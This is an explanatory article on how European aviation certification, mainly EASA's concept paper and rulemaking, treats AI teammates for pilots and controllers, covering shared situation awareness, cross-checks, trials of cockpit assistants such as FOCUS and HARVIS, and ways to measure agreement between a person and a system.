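# Human-AI teaming in aviation: what certification should check about shared awareness, diagnosis, negotiation and adaptation

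## How aviation approves AI systems, and what it means by a human-AI team

In human-AI teaming in aviation, a person, usually a pilot or an air traffic controller, shares operational work with a system that contains artificial intelligence. Autopilots have flown aircraft for decades, but they do what engineers programmed them to do, and the crew sets their targets. An AI teammate would maintain its own assessment of the flight, detect failures and diagnose their causes, point out flaws in the pilot's plan, and take on or hand back tasks during the flight. An aviation authority has to approve such a system before it can enter service.

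The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is that authority for aircraft designs in the European Union, and it also drafts technical rules for the rest of civil aviation. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. One chapter lists what a company would have to build for human-AI teaming.

### Applicants, requirements and evidence

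The organisation that wants to put a system into service, called the applicant, must show that the system meets the requirements. The authority examines the case and grants or refuses approval. For a new airliner system, the applicant is typically a manufacturer. In air traffic control, the service provider runs its own change process, which covers equipment, procedures and staff together, and the competent authority approves the whole change.

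A requirement specifies a result. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for demonstrating that result, such as an analysis, an inspection or a simulator trial with working pilots. The records of that work are the evidence. EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance for many rules, and an applicant may propose another if it demonstrates the result equally well.

The AI concept paper follows the same pattern. Each numbered "objective" is something the applicant should achieve, and many come with a means of compliance, called "anticipated" because no AI rule yet exists to comply with. Under objective CO-05, for instance, the applicant should document how the views of end users (the pilots or controllers who will work with the system) shaped its development. The anticipated means is to involve end users' representatives in planning, design and testing. When Boeing tried this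 on an experimental taxiing system, its team consulted a human performance expert and a representative user, turned their input into design requirements, and tracked those requirements through verification.

The authority requires more evidence for systems whose failure would do more harm. Engineers list the ways a system can fail and grade the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance puts the limit for a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work out failure rates for a valve or a circuit board, but software does not wear out, so nobody assigns it one, and the authority requires a more rigorous development process instead. The degree of rigour is called the assurance level. On aircraft it runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic,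 to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. European air traffic software has a parallel scale from 1 to 4.

Part of this scheme does not work for machine learning. With ordinary software, a reviewer can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. A trained model's behaviour comes from data, so EASA moves the scrutiny to the data and the training. The applicant has to show that the examples cover the operational design domain (the conditions under which the AI component is to work) and that the model still performs on cases outside its training set. EASA calls this learning assurance. It concedes that some means of compliance for the highest levels do not exist yet, so in 2024 it capped the levels it would accept. For models trained on labelled examples, it would at first accept no AI component containing items at levels A or B on aircraft, or levels 1 or 2 in air traffic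 software. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, the highest levels allowed were D on aircraft and 4 in air traffic software. Applicants also may not justify a lower level for a part inside the AI component, as engineers can elsewhere by adding an independent backup.

The cap matters for teaming because a virtual co-pilot that could cause a crash through one wrong action would apparently need level A, unless conventional equipment around it caught the error in time. The 2024 paper therefore contains objectives for a partner that its own cap would exclude from the most consequential work.

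Flight-deck equipment, with or without AI, already has to satisfy two rules in CS-25, EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes. Under CS 25.1302, the applicant must show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the equipment. Controls and information must be clear and accessible, and the equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, allow them to manage their own errors. CS 25.1322 requires designers to rank alerts as warnings (the crew must know and act at once), cautions (know at once, act later) or advisories, and to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. Both rules suit displays, controls and alarms, but an AI system might also dispute the pilot's plan, and neither rule sets out how an applicant should show that such a dispute would go well.

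### From assistance to collaboration

EASA classifies AI systems by how much of the deciding and acting they do. The scale builds on a 2000 model by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which splits automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
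| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, with decisions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the user can override when an alert calls for it | Limited |
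| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

EASA (2026) lists four broad levels in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors. It also includes a Level 0 below these, for background analysis that has no direct user and no link to a decision.

EASA gives each AI system one fixed level, set by its highest capability, whereas ordinary automation can move between levels during a flight. A system able to collaborate is Level 2B even while it is only cooperating.

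In cooperation, the AI system helps the end user reach their own goal. It follows a division of tasks set in advance and gives the user feedback on what it does. It does not need to share situation awareness with the user, which would mean having a common understanding of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. In collaboration, the AI system and the user work toward a common goal and solve problems together. They share situation awareness and can change strategy and reassign tasks in real time, so communication is essential.

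The allocation scheme is the whole set of tasks that could go to either party, and the task allocation pattern is who has which task at a given moment. EASA fixes the scheme at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At Level 2A the designer also sets the patterns in advance, while at Level 2B they can change during the flight. EASA's example of collaboration is a descent in which the AI system manages speed, using throttle and airbrakes, and the pilot manages attitude and trim. The pilot leaves the throttles alone because no task belongs to both at once, but a task may pass from one to the other later in the flight.

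### Where the line falls: Boeing's auto-taxi system

Boeing's taxiing system, which the company has been researching under an innovation partnership with EASA, is close to that line. It receives ground control's messages over the ordinary radio, picks out those addressed to its own flight, processes the taxi clearance and repeats it to the controller. This repetition, called a readback, lets the controller catch a mishearing. The system then plans and displays a route. The pilots confirm the route and activate the system, which controls the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering and detects obstacles with lidar, a laser ranging sensor. It can stop for an obstacle, follow it or go around it. The pilots monitor throughout and can take over at any time.

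The concept paper classifies the system as Level 2A because it controls the aircraft, rather than only advising the crew, and carries out a predefined task to support the crew's goal of getting safely to the gate or the runway.

Human approval is unevenly spread through this sequence. The pilots approve the route before the aircraft moves. Nobody approves the readback before it goes out; a pilot who hears a mistake corrects it afterwards. If ground control amends the clearance on the way, the system processes the change, adjusts the route and reads back again, and Boeing's scenario includes no second confirmation at that point. (Boeing's list of responsibilities does have the system ask for approval of a route before executing it, which may cover amended routes too.)

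EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. By that definition, a machine that answers a controller on its own has a little authority, although Level 2A is supposed to leave all of it with the user. The machine still counts as Level 2A because EASA's test requires that the user be able to cross-check every decision and intervene in every action, but not that the user approve them beforehand. The division of labour is also fixed, and the system never proposes swapping tasks with the crew.

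The classification is still debatable, however. Boeing's design gives the pilots the system's goals, constraints and view of the situation in real time, which resembles the sharing that EASA associates with Level 2B, and EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level. The automatic readback also has a practical drawback, because the controller learns from it what the machine processed but not whether the pilots understood the same thing.

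### The five capabilities

The choice between Levels 2A and 2B decides how much an applicant has to prove, because EASA wrote its main teaming objectives for Level 2B. It expects Level 2A (cooperation) systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems. For Level 2B (collaboration), it lists five capabilities: sharing elements of situation awareness, identifying and diagnosing abnormal situations, evaluating the end user's proposed solution, negotiation and argumentation, and adaptivity. Objectives HF-01 to HF-09 (HF for human factors) turn these into design goals. The matching of objectives to capabilities below is approximate, since some objectives serve more than one capability.

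| Objective | What the AI system should be able to do | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own representation of the situation | Sharing situation awareness |
| HF-02 | Reinforce the end user's situation awareness | Sharing situation awareness |
| HF-03 | Enable and support shared situation awareness | Sharing situation awareness |
| HF-04 | Request a cross-check from the user when procedures call for validation of its decision | Sharing situation awareness |
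| HF-05 | In complex normal operations, identify a suboptimal strategy and argue for a better one | Evaluating the user's solution; negotiation |
| HF-06 | In complex abnormal operations, identify the problem and share the root cause, a resolution strategy and the consequences | Diagnosis |
| HF-07 | Detect poor decision-making by the user when time is critical, alert and assist | Evaluating the user's solution |
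| HF-08 | Propose alternative solutions and support its position | Negotiation |
| HF-09 | Change the task allocation pattern, or accept the user's change to it | Adaptivity |

In HF-01, EASA uses "situation representation" for the system and keeps "situation awareness" for people, to avoid treating the system as a person. HF-04 extends beyond Level 2B in one respect, because its anticipated means of compliance also calls for Level 2A systems to give feedback early enough for the user to veto a decision. HF-05 and HF-06 each have a corollary that the system can act on the user's rejection of a proposal or on the user's counter-arguments.

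EASA warned in 2024 that current AI "may not be at a level commensurate with" what some of its objectives anticipate. Its two worked examples of teaming on the flight deck are Boeing's research system and Proxima, an imagined virtual co-pilot. Products shown since then are lower on the scale. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a contest at the agency's September conference, for which EASA picked 10 finalists from 50 submissions. The cockpit system among them, from the Spanish firm Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information and compare options, and the company stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. He is quoted in *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the agency's AI proposals from Halldale, which covers aviation training.

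### Which texts bind anyone

Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. It can still affect a single project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA and one applicant record how they will handle a particular matter.

Rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to turn the paper into regulation. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, build on Issue 02 and divide the work into four parts. EASA is to propose a general framework, write generic means of compliance and guidance for it, adapt the rules of the aviation domains named in the EU's AI Act, and then adapt those of other domains, such as aerodromes. The list of regulations and frameworks to amend has seventeen entries, from initial airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

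The first result was a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. The Czech civil aviation authority's notice, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), gives its full title, which shows that it contains detailed specifications with means of compliance and guidance. EASA issues these by its own decision, and they rank below EU regulations. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported at the time that a second NPA would follow in 2026 to incorporate the framework into the rules for each domain.

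EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and would bar safety-related ones from learning in service. EASA didn't specify an assurance level in that statement, so the proposal may not keep the agency's 2024 exclusion of levels A and B. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to rules that could give AI even limited operational authority, and Level 2B is defined by partial authority.

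Public comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. According to Ryan, EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal by 10 September. Waller's slides for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give 2027 as the end of this consolidation phase. ED-324, the industry standard that applicants would use alongside the rules, is also unfinished. In mid-November, *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) still listed it among "emerging standards".

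EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue widens the scope to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which reasons over explicit knowledge) and Level 3. The issue is a consultation draft of a non-binding paper, so it is further from law than the NPA.

Some of the vocabulary has also changed. In Issue 02, "human-AI teaming" covers both cooperation and collaboration. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, applies the term only to collaboration. The essay also describes a new idea, "net safety benefit", under which an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. If EASA adopts that, the 2024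 cap would be easier to work within for systems whose makers promise they will catch pilots' mistakes. The objectives in the table above are also the March 2024 versions, so an applicant would need to check them against both later texts.

In December 2026, applicants are legally bound by older rules, the aviation Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and the Commission's regulations under it. Certification specifications such as CS-25 become binding on a project once EASA includes them in that project's certification basis, the agreed list of requirements for the design. A company applying to certify an AI co-pilot now would have to meet those rules and any special conditions EASA wrote for the novel features. It could use the concept paper to see roughly what to expect.

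### The AI Act's indirect role

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the AI Act), applies to aviation indirectly. Chapter III, Section 2 contains the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

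None of that applies directly to an aircraft system. The Act lists the Basic Regulation in Section B of Annex I, which covers sectors that it leaves mainly to their own rules. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation so that when the Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This places a fairly soft duty on the rule-maker. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

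Collaboration as EASA defines it looks compatible with Article 14, since the end user can intervene in every action even at Level 2B. Whether a busy pilot could do so in practice needs to be tested. Level 3 is harder to reconcile with Article 14. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 adds two forms of oversight for Level 3: a remote person who intervenes when alerted, and an independent system that monitors in place of a human.

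The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main high-risk obligations, originally due on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products under Section A of Annex I. Aviation is in Section B, so neither date determines when Article 14 will affect aircraft manufacturers. That depends on when the Commission and EASA finish the aviation rules. The Omnibus also amended seven more articles of the Basic Regulation to include the duty to take the Act's requirements into account. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces these articles. The amending law's recital treats this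 change as a technical correction.

Another change in the same law could matter more to makers of AI partners. The duty in Article 108 covers only safety components, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows that term. An AI system now has a safety function only if the provider's intended purpose for it is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience are excluded. Boeing expects its taxiing system to make crews more aware of their surroundings and to reduce their workload. The first aim sounds like a safety function and the second like assistance. Because the exclusion requires assistance to be the sole purpose, the system would probably still count as a safety component. A company that described its virtual assistant purely as workload relief could argue that Article 108 does not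 apply to it. That argument would help little with EASA, whose safety assessment starts from what happens when the system fails, whatever purpose the maker has declared.

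## Sharing situation awareness between operator and system

EASA lists shared situation awareness first, and the other four capabilities depend on it. A system that has the wrong runway or an old weather report cannot properly diagnose a problem or usefully criticize a pilot's plan.

Objectives HF-01 to HF-04 form four steps, and the system's representation of the situation can diverge from the user's at any of them.

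| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a representation (HF-01) | Aircraft or traffic data, weather, terrain, clearances, the user's actions | An estimate of the present situation and of what comes next | Old or invalid data; no information about the user's intentions |
| Inform the user (HF-02) | That estimate, the phase of flight, the user's tasks and questions | A selection of facts, on a display or by voice | Too much information, or the one important fact missing |
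| Align the two versions (HF-03) | The system's estimate and whatever the user says, does or enters | A common basis for decisions | A mismatch that nobody notices; a human error copied into the system |
| Request a cross-check (HF-04) | A decision that procedures require someone else to validate | Confirmation, correction or veto | A request that comes too late; approval without any real checking |

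### Theories of situation awareness

Most research uses a definition of situation awareness that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1988. The definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a pilot waiting to land reads the fuel gauge and hears that the delay is 20 minutes (perception). The pilot realises that waiting that long would use up the fuel reserved for reaching another airport (comprehension), and expects to have to divert within ten minutes (projection).

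Pilots can fail at any of these levels. A pilot who never looks at the fuel gauge has a perception problem. A brighter fuel display won't help one who reads the gauge correctly but forgets about the reserve, because that is a comprehension problem.

The levels also influence one another, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain in their review of the theories in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. What people expect affects where they look. This is the central idea of the perceptual cycle model, in which a mental model guides the search for information and the information then corrects the mental model. A pilot with a mistaken mental model may therefore keep looking in places where nothing contradicts it.

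In Endsley's approach, a team's awareness depends on whether each member knows what their own role requires. Shared awareness is the part of that knowledge that several roles require. In 2006, Stanton and colleagues proposed a rival theory, distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Members need compatible views rather than identical ones, and they pass on only what a colleague can use. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the AI system manages speed and the pilot manages attitude. The pilot doesn't need to follow each throttle movement but must know when the system can no longer hold the planned speed.

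Gao and colleagues prefer the distributed view for human-AI teams because the work is complex and changes quickly. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a Chinese-language paper, applies the idea of shared awareness to an airliner with a single pilot, an intelligent onboard system and a ground station. It calls for "information symmetry" among the three, more than Stanton's theory would require.

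The theories lead to different tests. Under Endsley's theory, an examiner could put the same questions to the pilot and the system and compare the answers. Under Stanton's, the examiner would check whether each fact reached whoever needed it in time. EASA's definition of shared awareness, which requires "a shared comprehension of the situation at hand", is closer to Endsley's. However, EASA accepts under HF-02 that users need not analyse all the data. An applicant could cover both theories by listing, for each task, the facts both parties must have and those one can keep for the other.

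### Air France 447: a crew without a common picture

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. According to the final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, the crew never identified the stall.

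The three pilots had different pieces of information. The sidesticks on an A330 move independently, so the other co-pilot could not feel that the pilot flying was pulling back. At one point the pilot flying had the impression that the aircraft was going too fast, and his colleague told him not to extend the airbrakes. The pilot flying had been holding the nose up for some time, which was probably the most useful fact anyone on the flight deck had, but he mentioned it less than a minute before impact, when it was too late to help. The captain then told him not to climb.

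The aircraft's data also misled the crew. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that drive the stall warning, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could make the warning start again.

An AI system with the same probes would have lost its airspeed data too. To help, it would have had to mark the airspeed as unknown and rely on pitch, thrust, altitude and rate of descent. It could have told the other pilots about the sidestick, since the aircraft records the stick's position. The accident is therefore a good test case for HF-01, but it cannot show that an AI system would have saved the flight, because a crew already ignoring a stall warning may ignore another message too.

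*FOCUS*, a 2024 paper by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues on an assistant for startled pilots, quotes the BEA's finding that training at the time "does not promote and test the capacity to react to the unexpected".

### Building the system's representation

EASA defines a situation representation as a collection of data on the environment, the system and the end user, which the AI system processes to extrapolate to the near future. Collecting, processing and extrapolating correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Under the anticipated means of compliance, the system needs the relevant data for every task allocation pattern, over a long enough period to form an accurate representation. It also needs enough computing power to finish its analysis in a time the user would find acceptable.

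The condition about allocation patterns means that a system has to follow the data for tasks it may take over later. For example, a system that manages only speed but may later take over navigation has to follow terrain and route data before it does so. If it starts collecting those data only when it takes over, it will have no history to work from.

Air traffic control research has a similar goal, described in a European research call on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, as "artificial situational awareness" of an airspace sector or an airport. The proposed systems would combine machine learning with a reasoning engine to assess how aircraft and other objects interact, predict future states and explain their conclusions.

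Stale data are particularly dangerous because an old value looks the same as a new one. A weather report from 25 minutes ago may describe a dry runway that a storm has since flooded. Each item in the representation should therefore carry its source, timestamp and maximum age. The maximum age would be a few seconds for a nearby aircraft's position and much longer for an airport's opening hours. An authority can test this by freezing one data feed in a simulator and checking whether the system marks the value as old, lowers its confidence in anything calculated from it, and alerts the user if the change matters.

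The user is the hardest part of the situation for a system to represent. Engineers have been trying since at least the 1990s, when the experimental assistant CASSY inferred pilots' intentions and looked for conflicts between their actions and the situation. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes CASSY and later systems that use eye trackers or body sensors. An eye tracker can show that a pilot looked at the altimeter but not what the pilot understood, so its evidence is almost entirely about Endsley's first level, perception.

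### Selecting what the user needs

EASA's objective HF-02 requires the system to reinforce the user's situation awareness. Under the means of compliance, the system should select information with regard to the phase of the operation, the user's requests and the user's current task. It can present that information through conversation or a visual display. Separate objectives cover the wording and timing of explanations.

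One approach is to look for what the pilot has missed. The assistant FETA compares a pilot's gaze with the scanning patterns of 16 experienced airline pilots and gives a voice prompt, such as "check speed", if the pilot neglects an instrument for too long. Causse and colleagues report that, in a simulator trial with five professional pilots, the prompts redirected attention to the instruments but did not consistently improve flying. FETA slightly increased workload and speed deviations in easier scenarios, but tended to improve heading accuracy and situation awareness in harder ones. Its voice could also interfere with radio calls.

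Another approach is to adjust the amount and format of information to the pilot's workload. AdaptiveCoPilot measures workload with a headset that uses near-infrared light to detect changes in the brain's blood supply, and a language model changes the visual, spoken and written guidance in response. In a virtual reality cockpit, eight licensed pilots spent more time in what the researchers considered the optimal range for perception and working memory, and they finished tasks sooner. The comparison included randomly varied guidance, which makes it more convincing than a comparison only with no guidance. But the researchers developed the adaptation rules for preflight procedures, where a pilot can usually stop and read, so the results may not hold in an emergency.

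The system must also decide how much of its own reasoning to display. A common scheme is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014. It adapts Endsley's levels to what a person needs to know about an artificial agent:

- Level 1 gives the agent's goal and actions, for example "planning a diversion to Lyon".
- Level 2 adds the reasons, such as a closed runway at the destination and too little fuel to wait.
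- Level 3 adds what to expect, such as the arrival time and the fuel left on landing. A designer can include uncertainty here, for example a one-in-five chance that a storm reaches Lyon first.

HARVIS, an assistant for single-pilot operations, monitors the approach and suggests a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) when speed, position or configuration is too far off. Seven professional pilots flew approaches in an A320 simulator with and without it. Causse and colleagues report that the pilots' go-around decisions were significantly more accurate and timely with HARVIS, but their overall mental workload did not fall significantly. The pilots also reported high trust in the system, particularly when it communicated its reasoning.

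That trial compared HARVIS with no assistant, so it cannot separate the benefit of the reasons from the benefit of the advice. Higher trust is also ambiguous, because an explanation that makes people trust wrong advice does harm. A better experiment would give every pilot the same advice, vary only the display of reasons and uncertainty, and make the advice wrong in some trials. A display would be useful if it helped pilots accept good advice and reject bad advice.

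More detail can also make things worse. In another study, a version of HARVIS proposed new routes using weather, fuel, runway and medical information. Pilots said it sometimes displayed too much data and increased their workload. All of that information was relevant to a diversion, so the system has to leave out even relevant facts if they would not change the decision.

### HAIKU's startle assistant

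The EU-funded HAIKU project studied startle and surprise, which leave pilots with little capacity to take in information. Startle is a reflex to something sudden, such as a loud bang, while surprise comes from a mismatch between events and expectations. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), which draws on HAIKU's prototypes, says that startle usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. A second pilot may be able to take over for that time, but a single-pilot airliner would have nobody to do so.

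HAIKU's assistant, FOCUS, tries to calm the pilot and restore awareness. Green light around the screens and in the cockpit brightens and dims over ten seconds to guide the pilot's breathing, and a wristband simulates a heartbeat of 60 beats a minute. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and FOCUS scores each flight parameter by its importance, how fast it is changing and how long the pilot has neglected it. If the score drops below a threshold, a coloured box appears around the parameter as a caution. If it drops further, the caution becomes a warning. A glance at the instrument should clear the box.

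Duchevet and colleagues tested FOCUS in an A320 simulator with five pilots, four qualified on the A320 and one on Boeing aircraft. Each had about 20 minutes of training before flying alone. All five experienced a lightning strike on final approach that disconnected the automation, and three also experienced a cargo shift just after take-off. The researchers had not yet built a startle detector, so a person secretly did that job, a method known as "Wizard of Oz".

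The lightning startled and surprised pilots as intended, with average ratings of 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise on a ten-point scale. The cargo shift was milder, at 3.7 and 5. Pilots rated the awareness support at 3.85 out of 5. One said he had missed a change in speed until FOCUS drew his attention to it, and another said FOCUS saved him time on a check he already planned to make.

The calming functions did less well. Pilots struggled to follow the breathing light while dealing with failed automation, and nobody noticed the wristband during the exercise. Nobody found the display of their physiological state useful. It was there partly to explain why the assistant had switched itself on, but once the emergency began the pilots had no attention to spare for it, so it could not improve shared awareness, however accurate it was.

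The eye tracker also failed several times to register that pilots were looking at the heading and the localizer (the guidance that keeps an aircraft lined up with the runway), so red boxes stayed around information they had already seen. The accumulated boxes confused the pilots about where to look first. In HF-03's terms, the system had a wrong representation of the user, and glancing at the information did not correct it as it normally would.

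The researchers acknowledge that five pilots are too few for statistical conclusions. The trial also had no comparison flight without the assistant, and the ratings are opinions rather than measurements of what pilots knew. The trial supports further work on directing attention and gives much weaker support for the breathing light. CORDIS also lists a HAIKU report on validation results, so there may be later evidence from the project.

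A working product would need to detect startle by itself. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of that problem, since startle and surprise can affect performance differently but are hard to tell apart in practice. Training pilots to manage startle is an alternative that needs no detector. In an EASA study, pilots who applied a startle management technique were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. A fair trial of FOCUS would therefore compare it with both trained and untrained pilots.

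### When the two versions disagree

HF-03 requires the AI system to support shared awareness, and its means of compliance adds two conditions. The applicant should ensure that the shared awareness "reflects that of the end user". The system should also be able to modify its own situation awareness when the user asks. (EASA uses the human term for the machine here, despite the distinction it draws in HF-01.)

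These conditions can conflict with safety. Suppose an airliner is descending through cloud. Its altimeter calculates altitude from air pressure, so the crew has to enter the local sea-level pressure. The controller gives 1001 hectopascals. The AI system processes the message correctly, but the pilot hears and enters 1011. Near sea level, one hectopascal corresponds to about 28 feet, so the pilot's altimeter reads about 280 feet too high. The system flags the difference, but the pilot, busy and sure of the number, tells it to use 1011.

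If the system replaces its value with the operator's, both have the same wrong altitude and the alert disappears. The error then carries into every later calculation that uses the altitude. Yet shared awareness would appear to have improved if it were measured only by whether the two agree. Something similar could have happened on Air France 447 if an assistant had accepted the pilot's impression that the aircraft was flying too fast.

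EASA still has good reasons to let the user correct the system. Pilots can look out of the window and talk to the controller, and they may have newer information. If the controller had just changed the pressure to 1011 and the system had missed the message, the same instruction from the pilot would have corrected a machine error. The system may be unable to tell these cases apart at the time.

A safer design would separately store the system's own estimate (with its source and time), the value the pilot gave, and the working value for the joint task. When the pilot asks for 1011, the system changes the working value immediately but keeps its own estimate. It also records an open disagreement and displays a small marker next to the altitude.

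The system then keeps checking both values against new evidence. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly, so it could reveal the error over terrain of known elevation. The system would raise the disagreement again if such evidence arrived, or before the aircraft descended below a safe altitude, and close it once the evidence settled it. To avoid repeated messages about small differences, the designer would set thresholds based on whether a difference could change a decision. For example, a difference of 280 feet matters close to the ground, while ten feet hardly matters at cruising altitude.

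It is unclear whether this design would comply with the 2024 text. "Reflects" could mean that the shared version must match the user's, or only that it must include an accurate record of what the user thinks. The condition about modification is harder to satisfy, because it refers to the system's individual awareness, and the design is meant to preserve the system's own estimate. EASA could resolve this by requiring the system to act on the user's correction while keeping any evidence against it.

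The later texts appear to keep the general requirement. The company 120magl's blog summary of NPA 2025-07 lists support for shared human-AI situational awareness under specification DS.AI.170. mefby also describes shared awareness as part of Level 2B in Proposed Issue 03. Neither summary gives the exact wording, so it is unclear whether the later texts keep the condition about changing the system's awareness on request.

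### Asking for a cross-check

Crews and controllers have a second person check certain decisions before anyone acts on them. This catches errors and keeps the second person informed about what the first is doing. HF-04 extends this practice to the AI system's decisions. Under the means of compliance, the user must get the information in time, have a real opportunity to intervene and remain aware of the situation afterwards. The system should also choose a suitable channel, such as a visual message when the user is listening to the radio.

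A cross-check adds little if it relies on the same data as the decision. In the altimeter example, a system that had copied the pilot's incorrect pressure setting might ask, "Altitude 2,000 feet, confirm?" The pilot would look at an altimeter with the same error and say yes. Asking the pilot to read the pressure from the original weather message would be a better check because it uses independent evidence. But it takes longer, so designers should save it for decisions where an error could be serious.

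A pilot can veto a system's action only if the system waits long enough for a response. If the pilot needs four seconds to notice and read a request, five to check it and three to respond, a system that acts after ten seconds acts too soon. Applicants should measure these times with busy crews. They also have to decide what the system does if nobody answers, which HF-04 does not specify. It may be right for the system to go ahead with an urgent manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, but a change of route can usually wait.

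### Measuring awareness and agreement

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is one of three common ways to measure a person's situation awareness. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant questions covering Endsley's three levels, such as what the current speed is, whether the fuel is sufficient and which aircraft will come into conflict next. Comparing the answers with the simulator's records gives an objective score, but the freeze interrupts the task and the answers depend partly on memory.

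The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The participant first accepts a question and then answers it. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the speed and accuracy of the answer indicate awareness. Participants can score well by knowing where to find a fact without memorising it, which suits the distributed view of awareness. However, the question can alert participants to something they had missed. With an AI partner, the experimenter should also record whether the participant consulted the original instrument or just read the answer from the AI system.

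Self-ratings of situation awareness are relatively easy to collect. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their understanding, the demands on their attention and the attention they had available. The short version calculates awareness as understanding − (demand − supply). People cannot account for information they don't know they missed, so a pilot who is confident but wrong about the altitude could get a high score. Self-ratings are therefore weak evidence for certification, although they can help explain other results.

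None of these methods by itself measures whether an operator and a machine agree. The air traffic assistant CODA uses a broader score that combines body signals, behaviour and participants' ratings to assess the human-AI team. Causse and colleagues report favourable simulation results, but such a score can be good even when the controller and the system have different information.

A more direct method would be to ask the user each SAGAT question and run the same query on the system's log. The experimenter would set a tolerance for each question and compare both answers with the simulator's true state. The table gives invented results for 40 questions in two cases. In the first, the system keeps its own estimate, and in the second, it copies every answer from the user.

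| Result | System keeps its estimate | System copies the user |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28 | 32 |
| Only the user right | 4 | 0 |
| Only the system right | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Same answer, right or wrong | 30 | 40 |
| At least one right | 37 | 32 |

When the system copies the user's answers, agreement rises from 75% to 100%. The share of questions that both get right also rises, from 70% to 80%, because the system drops its own mistakes. But it also drops its correct answers to five questions the user got wrong, so it can no longer correct the user on them, and the number of questions that at least one of them gets right falls from 37 to 32. An authority that required only high agreement would therefore favor the worse design.

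Agreement scores also need a correction for chance, since two parties guessing at yes-or-no questions will often agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, makes this correction by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If observed agreement is 75% and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5.

The applicant should then report how many of the disagreements the system pointed out, how long that took and how many ended with the correct value in use. The first case has ten disagreements, including nine in which one party was right and one in which both were wrong in different ways.

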